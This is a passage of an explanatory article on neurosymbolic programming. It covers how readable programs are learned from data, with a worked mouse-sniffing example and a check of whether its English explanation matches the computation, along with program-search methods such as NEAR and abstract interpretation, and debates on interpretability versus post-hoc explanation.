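# Neurosymbolic programming: learning readable, checkable programs from data, and whether they explain themselves

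## What it means to learn a program from data

Neurosymbolic programming is a form of machine learning that produces a computer program. The program combines operations that people chose for the task, such as measuring a distance or comparing two numbers, and may use a neural network for part of the work. *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) treats the field as an extension of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. Classical program synthesis starts from exact requirements, such as passing every test in a list. Neurosymbolic programming can use such requirements too, but it usually starts from examples and aims for a program that fits them approximately and still works on new ones.

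### Data, candidates and error

This kind of machine learning starts from training data, which pairs inputs with the outputs that people consider right. The input might be a video frame showing two mice, and the output a biologist's note on whether one mouse is sniffing the other. The designer also chooses a class of candidate functions, which are the rules the method may consider for getting from input to output, and a measure of error, such as the share of frames a candidate labels wrongly. The method then searches the class for a candidate with low error. Since a candidate can do well by memorising its training data, researchers judge it on examples they kept out of training.

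In deep learning, the class is everything a neural network of a given layout can compute. The network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic containing thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the error is low. For nearly any data, some setting of the weights will fit, but a single weight rarely has a meaning a person could look up. In neurosymbolic programming, the class is the set of programs one can write in a small, purpose-built language.

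A toy case from the *Neurosymbolic Software Tutorial*, an online exercise, illustrates the difference. The data are 500 random paths of ten points each on a plane, where every point above the horizontal axis is labeled 0 and every point below it is labeled 1. The language has nine operations, including addition, multiplication, if-then-else, a weighted sum with adjustable weights (`linear`), and `map`, which applies one function to each point of a path. The search returned `(output (map (linear)))`, a program that takes each point, computes weighted sums of its coordinates, and turns the result into a label. It does not use if-then-else, which the tutorial had expected to be useful. A reader cannot tell from the program's text alone where the border between the two labels runs, because that also depends on the weights.

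### A grammar, and one program derived from it

The small language is a domain-specific language, or DSL. People design it before learning starts, and no learned program can use an operation that they left out. Its basic operations are its primitives, and its grammar is the list of rules for fitting them together. Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, designed one for labelling the behaviour of tracked animals and basketball players. A cut-down version, with just enough in it for the mice, looks like this:

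```
Program ::= map (fun x_t. E) x
E       ::= if E > 0 then E else E
          | add(E, E)
          | DistAffine(x_t)
          | AccAffine(x_t)
```

`::=` means "may become" and the bar means "or". `x` stands for a whole recording and `x_t` for one frame of it. `DistAffine` takes the distance between the two mice, multiplies it by a weight and adds a constant called the bias. `AccAffine` does the same with four measurements of acceleration, each with its own weight. `E` is a blank still to be filled using one of the rules.

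To derive a program, one starts from `Program` and applies one rule at a time until no blank remains:

```
map (fun x_t. E) x
map (fun x_t. if E > 0 then E else E) x
map (fun x_t. if DistAffine(x_t) > 0 then E else E) x
map (fun x_t. if DistAffine(x_t) > 0 then AccAffine(x_t) else E) x
map (fun x_t. if DistAffine(x_t) > 0 then AccAffine(x_t)
                                     else DistAffine(x_t)) x
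```

After five rules, the last line is complete. This line is the program's architecture, meaning its discrete structure before anyone has set the numbers. Those numbers, here six weights and three biases, are the program's parameters.

Even this tiny grammar allows many architectures, because `E` can become an expression with more `E`s inside it. There are 2 ways to fill a blank with a single primitive, 14 if the filling can be up to two levels deep, 2,942 for up to three levels, and more than 25 billion for up to four. The full grammar is larger and includes, for example, a `fold` operation that runs through a sequence and accumulates a result.

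A DSL can also contain neural networks as primitives. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (2024) describes the usual DSL as a mix of hand-defined operators, some readable, like if-then-else, and some neural, like an image-recognition network. Shah and colleagues wanted readable results, so they kept neural parts out of their finished programs and limited their library of adjustable functions to weighted sums plus a bias.

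### The learning problem

Learning a program means choosing an architecture and its parameters together. Shah and colleagues write the architecture as α and the parameters as θ, and state the problem in one line:

$$(\alpha^*, \theta^*) = \arg\min_{(\alpha,\theta)} \big( s(\alpha) + \zeta(\alpha,\theta) \big)$$

The expression "arg min" means "the pair that makes the following quantity smallest", and the asterisks mark that pair. The structural cost *s*(α) is the sum of the costs of all the grammar rules in the derivation, counting a rule each time it appears. Each rule has a cost of zero or more. The prediction error ζ(α, θ) is the probability that the program gives the wrong label on an example drawn at random from the source of the data.

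Suppose every rule adds 0.01 to a program's structural cost. The program above then has a structural cost of 0.05. Replacing one of its primitives with a further `if` and three primitives would add three rules, so the longer program is preferred only if it cuts the error by more than three percentage points. The penalty on length is partly meant to keep programs readable. Shah and colleagues expect architectures with a lower structural cost to be easier for people to interpret, and they call structural cost a proxy for interpretability.

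Nobody knows the true error, since that would take every example the source could ever produce, so in practice researchers estimate it from samples. They fit the parameters on the training set by gradient descent, a procedure that works out how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly and then moves them all in the direction that lowers it. They compare architectures on a second set of examples and report results on a third. (NEAR, the search method of Shah and colleagues, avoids trying every architecture by letting neural networks stand in for the blanks.)

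Their experiments also replace the plain error rate with one derived from the F1 score, which suits rare events better. F1 combines the share of reported sniffs that are real with the share of real sniffs that the program reports. A perfect program scores 1, and a program that never finds a sniff scores 0.

People choose how much weight to give simplicity. Shah and colleagues multiply *s*(α) by a factor λ and vary it. At λ = 8, the search found a very short program for detecting sniffing, which averages a weighted sum of the mice's positions over the last ten frames. They interpret it as detecting a sniff when the intruder is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom. This rule is easy to follow but performs poorly, with an F1 score of 0.22. At λ = 1, the search found a deeper program that combines position, velocity and distance. Its F1 score was 0.46, close to a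 neural network's 0.48, but they say it is harder to interpret.

### The mouse program, with its numbers

The architecture derived above is a real result. Shah and colleagues learned it from CRIM13, a collection of videos in which a strange mouse enters the cage of a resident mouse. Behaviour experts had labelled every frame. The program does not see the video itself. It receives 19 numbers per frame, which give the positions of the two mice and quantities computed from them, such as velocity, acceleration and the distance between the animals. The task is to mark the frames in which the resident is sniffing the intruder. With its learned parameters, the program computes the following for each frame, where *d* is the distance and *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the accelerations:

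```
if   0.0217·d − 0.2785 > 0
then −0.0007·a₁ + 0.0055·a₂ + 0.0051·a₃ − 0.0025·a₄ + 3.7426
else −0.2143·d + 1.822
```

The program reached an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries memory from one step to the next. The program has nine parameters, while a network of the size used has about 48,000.

Those accuracies make both models look better than they are, because sniffing is uncommon in CRIM13. *Muti-view Mouse Social Behaviour Recognition with Deep Graphical Model* (2020) describes the dataset's behaviours as "highly imbalanced". The recurrent network's accuracy and F1 together imply that sniffing fills at most about 16 per cent of the test frames, so a program that never reported a sniff would be right on at least about 84 per cent of them.

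Shah and colleagues explain the program in two sentences of English. If the mice are close together, the behavior is a sniff. Otherwise, it is a sniff if the difference between their accelerations is small.

The English explanation omits a middle range of distances where the program reports no sniff, assuming that a positive result means "sniff" and `if` has its ordinary meaning. The condition is positive when *d* exceeds 0.2785 / 0.0217, or about 12.8, so the distance rule in the last line applies below 12.8. That rule turns negative once *d* exceeds 1.822 / 0.2143, or about 8.5. The program therefore reports a sniff below 8.5, no sniff between 8.5 and 12.8, and a sniff again beyond 12.8 unless the accelerations are large.

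That objection fails, because the `if` in this language is not an ordinary `if`. Gradient descent needs a function without sudden jumps, so Shah and colleagues define the conditional as a blend of its two branches:

$$\sigma(\beta c)\cdot(\text{then-branch}) + \big(1-\sigma(\beta c)\big)\cdot(\text{else-branch})$$

Here *c* is the value of the condition and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how sharply the blend shifts from one branch to the other. They write that the blend becomes an ordinary `if` as β approaches 0, but in their formula β multiplies *c*, so this happens as β grows large, and at 0 the two branches are weighted equally. For the mice they set β = 1, which makes the shift very gradual. The table is calculated from the printed parameters, assuming that neither of the two mice is accelerating.

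| Distance | Share of the acceleration rule | Result with an ordinary `if` | Result with the blended `if` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 0.48 | −0.32 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 3.74 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 3.74 | −0.16 |

The gap between 8.5 and 12.8 is gone. Even when the mice touch, the acceleration rule supplies 43 per cent of the blend, and its large bias keeps the result positive until the distance reaches about 40.

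The first sentence of the English explanation therefore holds, at least for mice that are not accelerating. The second is less exact. When every acceleration is zero, the difference between them is also zero, but the result is slightly negative from about 40 to about 73, where the explanation would predict a sniff. The acceleration rule is also a weighted sum, so a large difference can raise or lower the result, depending on its sign. The weights are so small that, with the other accelerations at zero, the one with the largest weight would have to reach about −680 to cancel the bias. Shah and colleagues do not give the units of these features, so it is unclear whether real mice ever produce such values.

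The program is still readable. All of its parameters fit on three lines, and anyone with a calculator can repeat the check, which nobody could do by hand for 48,000 weights. But a reader has to know how the language defines `if`, which the text of the program does not show. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a later survey by Chaudhuri, one of the original authors, reprints the program and its explanation without noting that the conditional is a blend.

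### Learned structure and written structure

In the mouse example, the search chose the architecture. Researchers also use "neurosymbolic" for systems in which people write the logic and only the neural networks learn. DeepProbLog and Scallop, two programming languages for combining logic with neural networks, are mainly used this way. A standard demonstration is adding handwritten digits. A network estimates which digit each of two images shows, and a rule written by a programmer adds the two digits. The training data label each pair of images only with the correct sum. The error in the sum passes back through the rule to the network, which learns to recognise digits without labels for individual images.

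The broader usage is common. The *Tutorial on Neuro symbolic Programming* at ICSE 2024, a software engineering conference, offered practice in writing programs that combine neural networks with if-then-else statements. Chaudhuri and colleagues define the field to include both neurosymbolic programs and neurosymbolic learning algorithms. In their definition, a neurosymbolic *program* uses neural components and either contains symbolic components or joins its parts under explicit requirements, whoever wrote it. A neurosymbolic *learning algorithm* has to discover the program's architecture, and it may produce a program with no neural part, like the one for sniffing. They leave out designs such as the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a memory it can read and write, because nobody can split it into modules whose purpose a person would understand.

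Many systems lie between readable programs and neural networks. *Notebook 3*, a teaching exercise, has students fit three versions of a detector for one mouse investigating another. In the symbolic version, a person wrote `Window13Avg(Or(…, …))`, an average over a window of frames, and filled the two slots with simple readings of nose distance and acceleration. Its F1 was 0.60. Putting a small neural network in each slot raised the score to 0.71, and replacing the whole program with a recurrent network raised it to 0.76. These scores come from single runs on one task. The version with networks in its slots shows how a program can keep a readable outline while the parts that do the detecting become opaque.

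Whether a programmer wrote a rule or a search found it matters for any claim about explanation. If a programmer wrote the rule for addition, the readable rule was not learned from the data, and the open question is whether the network's "3" really means a three. A rule found by search is a finding about the data, and people have to work out what it means.

### Programs that act

A policy is a function from the current situation to an agent's next action, for example from a racing car's position and speed to a steering angle. Nobody can write down the right action for every moment of a race, so researchers usually train policies by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, often in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, say for distance covered without a crash. The training method then adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run. A programmatic policy is a policy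 written as a program. Learning one has the same form as learning a program that labels data, except that training minimizes lost reward instead of prediction error.

A symbolic controller can also be either written by a person or learned. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe two systems, CORE-RL and PROPEL, whose policies add a neural network's output to a symbolic controller's output as a correction. In CORE-RL, a person writes the controller and it never changes. PROPEL learns the controller as well as the network, synthesising it from standard building blocks of control engineering.

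### The claimed gains

Chaudhuri and colleagues, several of whom have built such systems, list potential benefits of neurosymbolic programming over training a neural network alone. Four of these are the main arguments for the field. A restricted language excludes many wrong functions before training begins, so fewer examples should be enough to find a good one. Loops, branches and other operations that suit the task should help a program keep working under conditions that differ from its training data. Existing software-analysis tools can prove that a short program is safe on every input in a stated range, which is difficult for a large network. A person can also read the program step by step and see how it gets from input to output.

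## Why a program is expected to explain itself

People expect learned programs to be explainable because programmers already understand software by reading it. Chaudhuri writes that a person interprets a learned program by reading its code and working out what the language's primitives mean. The computer runs the same code that people read, so nobody has to build a second system to describe the first. This argument rests on several premises, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

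### The case, premise by premise

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model actually performs. A program's text is faithful by construction, provided the reader knows the language's rules, such as how the blended `if` works in the mouse program.

A paraphrase of the program carries no such guarantee. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents learned programs that schedule work by choosing among standard priority rules. One program chooses MWR, a rule that favours the job with the most work remaining, whenever

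```
1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0
```

According to the paper, this means that the program picks MWR when operations are available (a high AO) and their durations vary little (a low ST). This paraphrase gets both signs right but leaves out the other three features and the constant. When all five features are zero, the sum is still 1.00, so the program can pick MWR without a high AO. The paper also suggests checking that a language model's paraphrase mentions only concepts in the program and gets the signs of the coefficients right, but the incomplete paraphrase above would pass this check.

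Readers also have to know the program's vocabulary. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues call a symbol public for a group if it is part of everyone's background knowledge in that group, and private otherwise. They work in inductive logic programming (ILP), an older relative of neurosymbolic programming that learns logic rules from examples and background knowledge. In one of their programs, the relation `p1` links one person to another if the first is the `father` or `mother` of the second. The relation `p` links two people if `p1` links the first to a third person and that third person to the second.

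Anyone who knows the words "father" and "mother" can work out that `p1` means parent and `p` means grandparent. Renaming "father" and "mother" to `q1` and `q2` doesn't change what the program computes or how long it is, but it removes the clue to what the rules mean. Some ILP systems also introduce symbols without human names when they invent helper rules like `p1`.

Linear models and shallow decision trees are already readable, so programs need some advantage over them. Chaudhuri argues that in a rich enough language even a short program can express a complex computation. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues compared programs with decision trees on tasks in which an agent moves around a grid. To climb a staircase, the agent has to repeat a four-step pattern until it reaches a marker. A program can do this with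 one loop, which a decision tree cannot express. The learned programs earned the full reward of 1.00 and the trees earned 0.02. The missing loop may not explain the whole gap, because the trees learned by imitating a neural network and so inherited its failures. On another task, collecting a marker from every square, the programs scored 0.45, the trees 0.51 and a neural network 0.90. Trivedi and colleagues found that a hand-written program for this task was longer and more complex than most of the programs their system had trained on.

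A program also leaves a trace for each input, which lists the conditions it checked and the operations it carried out. Trivedi and colleagues describe the trace as a chain of reasoning that lets people contest a bad decision. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) similarly distinguishes a whole rule set, which models every case, from the single rule that fires, which can explain one case.

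Finally, people can change a program once they have read it. Trivedi and colleagues asked non-experts to repair weak programs, and three edits raised the reward by 97.1 per cent on average. Existing analysis tools can also examine program text for properties that a reader might miss.

### Explanations made afterwards

The usual alternative is to use a black box, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret, and explain it later. This post-hoc explanation is typically a second, simpler model that imitates the black box.

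The second model can itself be a program. Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, proposed this for explaining single predictions. Their method takes one input *x*, such as a patient's record, and makes many randomly altered copies of it, *Z*. It runs the black box *f* on the copies and then searches for a short program *p* that gives the same answers:

$$\hat p = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathcal{L}(f,p,Z,\Pi_x) + \Omega(p)$$

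The first term measures how far the program and the black box disagree, and the weights Π give more importance to copies that resemble *x*. The second term, Ω, is the program's complexity. In the prototype, Ω is zero for programs with fewer than eight elements and infinite for all others. The objective closely resembles the one for learning a program from data, except that it measures error against another model's outputs instead of the true labels.

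Singh and colleagues chose programs because many people can already read code, and because one notation can express decision trees, linear models and rule lists. They showed examples from two datasets and left user studies for later. In an example on hospital readmission, the model being explained was a decision tree. The generated program was almost right, but it assumed that the patient was alive. They could spot the mistake because the tree was readable, unlike a real black box.

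*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that an explanation used alongside a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the black box completely, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

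Rudin also objects that an imitation can match a model's outputs without showing how the model produces them. Suppose a model predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a rule that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions even though the model never uses race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook such a rule for an explanation when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead.

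Her first objection applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "this score never falls when the number of past crimes rises", can be true of a black box without reproducing it.

Rudin's remedy is to build models that people can understand from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. She expects interpretable models to be nearly as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful features. Her main example is a model with three rules about age and past crimes that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors.

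Whether a program serves as a model or as an explanation can depend entirely on how people use it. Researchers often obtain a programmatic policy by distillation, training a program to imitate a neural network, such as one that drives a car. The program's text is a faithful explanation of the driving if the program then drives the car, but a post-hoc explanation if the network keeps driving. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) similarly cautions that logic rules extracted from networks often approximate the boundaries between a network's answers without describing how the network reaches them.

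One way to test a post-hoc program is to substitute it for the part of the network it describes. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this for attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each word draws on other words. They had a language model write Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone, then replaced heads with programs, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. Accuracy on question-answering tests held up until 30 to 40 per cent of the heads had been replaced.

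Replacing heads with programs gives stronger evidence than matching their outputs, but many of those heads hardly mattered. In GPT-2, deleting heads affected question answering about as little as replacing them, until roughly half were gone. For 95.8 per cent of GPT-2's heads, the best match was a program that the language model had written for a different head.

### One decision or the whole model

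In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method, for example whether anyone can prove that it settles on a single solution.

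Simulatability can mean that a person can follow one decision or that they can grasp the whole model, which can be much harder. A full decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path contains 1,048,575 questions in total. A patient person could follow any single decision, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind. A neural network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has only 13 parameters, so a person with a calculator could work through it. Lipton concludes that deep trees and long rule lists can be less transparent than compact networks. The small network might still not be decomposable, since its hidden units need not correspond to anything a person could name.

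A loop can make a program's trace longer than its text. The staircase program has the same text for a staircase of any length, but its trace grows by four moves with every step. Loops let a short program outdo a tree, but they can also make a single decision longer to follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, which restricts both the text and the trace. A tree of depth five has at most 31 questions, and each decision uses at most five of them. Limiting a program's length restricts only its text. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie had made a similar distinction between the effort of representing a program and the effort of executing it.

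Rudin agrees with Lipton that no single definition of interpretability fits every field. They differ mainly over how much is lost by requiring transparent models. Lipton warns that insisting on them to win doctors' trust might get in the way of improving health care. Rudin says she has not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needs a black box.

A reader can also understand a model without having reason to believe it. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The rule is easy to apply, but anyone who knows about weather will reject it.

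### What the premises need

| Premise | What it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The text is the model | The program itself is in use, and readers know the language's rules | Readers who study the text confidently predict the wrong outputs |
| The primitives have known meanings | Names that are public for the intended readers | Readers cannot say what a primitive computes, or a symbol responds to something other than its name |
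| Short programs do what shallow trees cannot | A language that suits the task | Equally readable trees or linear models perform as well |
| Each output has a trace | Few steps, none of them opaque | People who see the trace judge the decision no better than people who do not |
| People can edit the program | Changes with predictable effects | Readers' edits help no more than random ones |
| Tools can analyse it | A small program made of operations the tools support | The tools cannot settle useful questions about real learned programs |

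A program's size is hard to pin down because its length depends on its language. If the designers of the mouse language had included a primitive called `sniff`, the whole program could have been one word long, but readers would have had to understand a much more complicated primitive. Rudin cites a limit of about seven items, give or take two, on what people can handle at once, but a count of items is informative only if each item is easy to understand.

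A learning algorithm doesn't have to write programs the way people do. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that learned programs look more like the models experts write by hand. However, *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the programs that generate policies are designed to find policies with high reward, not necessarily readable ones. A length penalty favours short code, which can still be hard to understand.

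Neural parts create a further gap in the explanation. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes neurosymbolic models as typically interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning is limited in complexity and the neural and symbolic parts attach the same meanings to the symbols. Even then, the explanation is faithful only to the symbolic part. In a program that adds handwritten digits, a person can trace the answer 8 back to a 3 and a 5, but the trace does not show why the network read the first image as a 3.

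### Readable checkpoints

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, builds this limitation into the definition of "generative interpretability". A model has this property if its computation passes through intermediate checkpoints that people can understand without extra tools and can change, and if those changes carry through to the output. In Yang's example, a customer-service system calculates a refund at one checkpoint, where a person can inspect or correct the amount before the system acts on it.

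The definition describes a middle case, in which people can read checkpoints during the computation. They can read a small decision tree before it receives any input, while post-hoc methods recover an explanation only after the model has finished. Yang argues that one checkpoint is not enough to trace an error to its source, and that making a large language model readable throughout would sharply reduce the number of concepts it can represent.

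This definition requires less than the original case for programs did, since the steps between checkpoints may remain opaque. The refund system could show a wrong amount without showing how it reached that amount. Yang proposes the definition but reports no experiment with such a system. Building one as broad in scope as a language model would require a general-purpose set of symbols, which nobody has yet produced.

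### Michie's test

In 1988, as Muggleton and colleagues recount, Michie defined three levels of machine learning. Weak learning means a system's predictions improve with more data. Strong learning also requires the system to state what it has learned in symbolic form. Ultra-strong learning requires it to teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied only the training data.

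That year Michie was working on chess endgames that even experts had not mastered. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) wanted learned rules that both computers and people could interpret, and software that could tutor experts in subjects "beyond unaided human grasp". They sent 13 grandmasters a solution to one such endgame and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all asked for their comments to stay private.

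Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the ultra-strong test as a subtraction:

$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_{h}$$

Here τ_h is the average score of people who briefly studied the examples, and τ_ex is the average score of a similar group who studied the machine's explanation instead. Both groups answer new questions without looking back at the material. If the first group gets 60 per cent right and the second 80 per cent, the effect is 20 percentage points. A system can count as ultra-strong only if the effect is positive and a statistical test shows that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

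The test is demanding, but it measures something narrower than readability. If a task is easy enough for everyone to learn from the examples, even a perfectly clear program will show no effect. Because the comparison group studies examples, a positive result also does not show that a program teaches better than a post-hoc explanation of a neural network.

The effect can also be negative. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that people who studied a machine-learned theory too demanding for human readers did significantly worse than people who learned without help.

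## How programs are found

The case for readable programs depends on a computer being able to find one that is both short and accurate. Gradient descent can usually fit a program's parameters once its architecture is settled, but choosing the architecture is much harder. The number of candidates grows very quickly with program length, and an unfinished program has no error to measure, so there is no direct way to tell whether its completions will be any good.

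### Counting the candidates

The cut-down mouse grammar has one rule for the outer `map` and four rules for filling a blank. The table shows how many complete architectures the grammar yields, with two sums counted as different if their terms are in a different order. The last column is based on an illustrative training time of one minute per architecture.

| Rules applied | Complete architectures | Time to train them all |
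|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 2,240 | 37 hours |
| 15 | 1,061,632 | 2 years |
| 20 | 624,982,016 | 1,188 years |

Each extra rule between 15 and 20 multiplies the count by about 3.6. The full mouse language has more rules, so its counts grow faster.

If a program must pass every test, a synthesiser can sometimes prove that no completion of a half-written program will pass, and discard them all at once. Chaudhuri considers such pruning of limited value when the requirements are loose. A mouse program that mislabels a tenth of the frames may still be the best available, so the synthesiser cannot reject a program for one wrong answer. Data types help somewhat. HOUDINI, an early system he describes, skips programs whose parts have incompatible types, then trains each remaining architecture by gradient descent.

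The simplest method is enumeration, which tries complete programs in order of structural cost. It will eventually reach the best program, but this can take a long time. Shah and colleagues gave enumeration at least as much time as their own method on the sniffing data. Enumeration found programs three levels deep, while the programs their method found averaged six.

### Neural networks as stand-ins for missing code

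NEAR (Neural Admissible Relaxation) treats each derivation as a path through a graph. The path starts at the empty program, and each step applies one grammar rule. A step's weight is the structural cost its rule adds, and the last step's weight also includes the finished program's error. The path with the lowest total weight therefore leads to the program with the lowest sum of structural cost and error, which is the solution to the learning problem.

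A*, a standard algorithm for finding cheap routes, repeatedly extends the most promising unfinished program *u*. It ranks them by

$$f(u) = g(u) + h(u)$$

where *g* is the cost so far and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost. The remaining cost includes both the rules still to apply and the error of the finished program.

NEAR calculates *h* by putting a neural network into every blank. Each network must have the same input and output types as the missing code, so a blank that processes a sequence gets a recurrent network. Gradient descent trains the networks together with the program's parameters, and the resulting error is *h*. If even a flexible network cannot make a half-written program accurate, code from the DSL is unlikely to do better.

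The tree below shows a small search with invented numbers. Every rule has a penalty of 0.01, and only the two primitives may fill the blanks inside `if` and `add`, which leaves 14 possible programs. The tree omits the `> 0` in each condition.

```
                                      rules + error = total
map(E)                                0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11   extended 1st
├─ DistAffine                         0.02 + 0.22 = 0.24   complete
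├─ AccAffine                          0.02 + 0.35 = 0.37   complete
├─ add(E, E)                          0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17   extended 5th
│  ├─ add(DistAffine, E)              0.03 + 0.18 = 0.21
│  └─ add(AccAffine, E)               0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23
└─ if E then E else E                 0.02 + 0.11 = 0.13   extended 2nd
   ├─ if AccAffine then E else E      0.03 + 0.19 = 0.22
   └─ if DistAffine then E else E     0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15   extended 3rd
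      ├─ ... then DistAffine else E   0.04 + 0.17 = 0.21
      └─ ... then AccAffine else E    0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16   extended 4th
         ├─ ... else AccAffine        0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25   complete
         └─ ... else DistAffine       0.05 + 0.13 = 0.18   complete, returned
```

The search follows the `if` branch because its totals are lowest. After the fourth extension it has a complete program with a total of 0.18, but `add(E, E)` is still at 0.17 and might lead to a program with a lower total. The search extends it, gets totals of 0.21 and 0.23, and returns the program at 0.18. That program has the architecture of the sniffing program discussed earlier.

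In a tree this small, the method trains 13 models, only one fewer than enumeration would. It saves more in larger trees. In this tree, one training run was enough to set aside `if AccAffine then E else E` and its four completions, but in the full grammar a branch like that can contain millions of programs.

### Why the estimate is nearly a lower bound

A* is guaranteed to return the lowest-cost program if *h* is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost. NEAR's estimate can slightly exceed that cost, and Shah and colleagues show by how much.

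Let *J*(*u*) be the true remaining cost of an unfinished program *u*. A large enough network can approximate any function, so whatever code might go in the blank, some setting of the network's weights does almost the same thing. With those weights, the error is at most a small constant ε above the error of the program with that code. Finishing the program can also only add to its structural cost, because no rule has a negative cost. It follows that

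$$h(u) \le J(u) + \varepsilon$$

and Shah and colleagues call an estimate with this property ε-admissible.

The guarantee for the whole search follows from what A* had left to choose from when it stopped. Suppose it returned some program other than the cheapest, whose cost is *C*\*. Some unfinished program *u* on the route to the cheapest one was then still waiting. A* picks the lowest total, so the returned program's cost was no higher than the total for *u*:

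$$\text{cost returned} \;\le\; g(u) + h(u) \;\le\; g(u) + J(u) + \varepsilon \;=\; C^* + \varepsilon$$

A bad estimate can make the search return a worse program. In the toy tree, suppose training had gone wrong for `if E then E else E` and stopped at an error of 0.30. The true remaining cost was 0.16, from three more rules and a final error of 0.13, so the estimate would be 0.14 too high. The node's total would rise to 0.32, and the search would return `DistAffine` alone at 0.24, unless one of the sums had a lower total. That is worse than 0.18 but within the guaranteed limit of 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32.

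The guarantee is weak if ε is large, and ε depends on how well every network trains. Shah and colleagues also built a depth-first version, which drops any unfinished program whose total exceeds the cost of the best complete program so far. The same argument applies to both versions, yet their sniffing programs had average F1 scores of 0.37 and 0.45. Each average comes from only three runs, and test scores vary for other reasons too, but a gap that large gives no reassurance that ε is small.

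### Bounds from intervals

In *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation*, Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani (2024) argue that both of NEAR's assumptions usually fail in practice. A network that can imitate every program in the DSL would have to be very large, and ordinary training does not reliably find the best weights. They keep A* but replace the trained network with abstract interpretation, a technique that runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values.

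Their worked example has one recording with two frames. The mice are 101 units apart in the first frame and 65 apart in the second, and only the second frame shows a sniff. The unfinished program reports a sniff whenever the distance is at most some threshold between 0 and 100. The method works out what a whole range of thresholds could achieve, instead of trying each one.

| Range of thresholds | Frame at 101 | Frame at 65 | Possible accuracy |
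|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| 50 to 100 | right | uncertain | 0.5 to 1 |
| 50 to 75 | right | uncertain | 0.5 to 1 |
| 75 to 100 | right | right | 1 |

The search splits the full range into two halves and examines the upper one first, because its best possible accuracy is higher. It splits that half again and finds that every threshold from 75 to 100 gives perfect accuracy. It can then stop without examining the other ranges further.

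A* can use the top of each accuracy range as its estimate. This estimate may be too high but never too low, so the search does not wrongly discard a good program. The range is easy to calculate for operations whose output can move in only one direction as an input rises, since they need to be evaluated only at the two ends of the input's range. The method also works directly with accuracy and F1, which gradient descent cannot optimise because they change in jumps.

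Mell and colleagues tested the method on the mouse data with NEAR's DSL, and with a second language for querying video. It ran much faster than Metasketches, an earlier optimal synthesiser that relies on a constraint solver. The method is guaranteed to find the best program for the given examples only if the search finishes, and that program may not be the best for new recordings.

### Blending the grammar rules

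NEAR has to train a new model for every unfinished program it considers. *Differentiable Synthesis of Program Architectures* (Cui and Zhu, 2021) instead puts the whole grammar into one model and uses gradient descent to choose among the rules. The tool is called dPads.

At each blank, dPads evaluates every rule that could go there and takes a weighted average of the results:

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_k \frac{e^{w_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}\, f_k(x)$$

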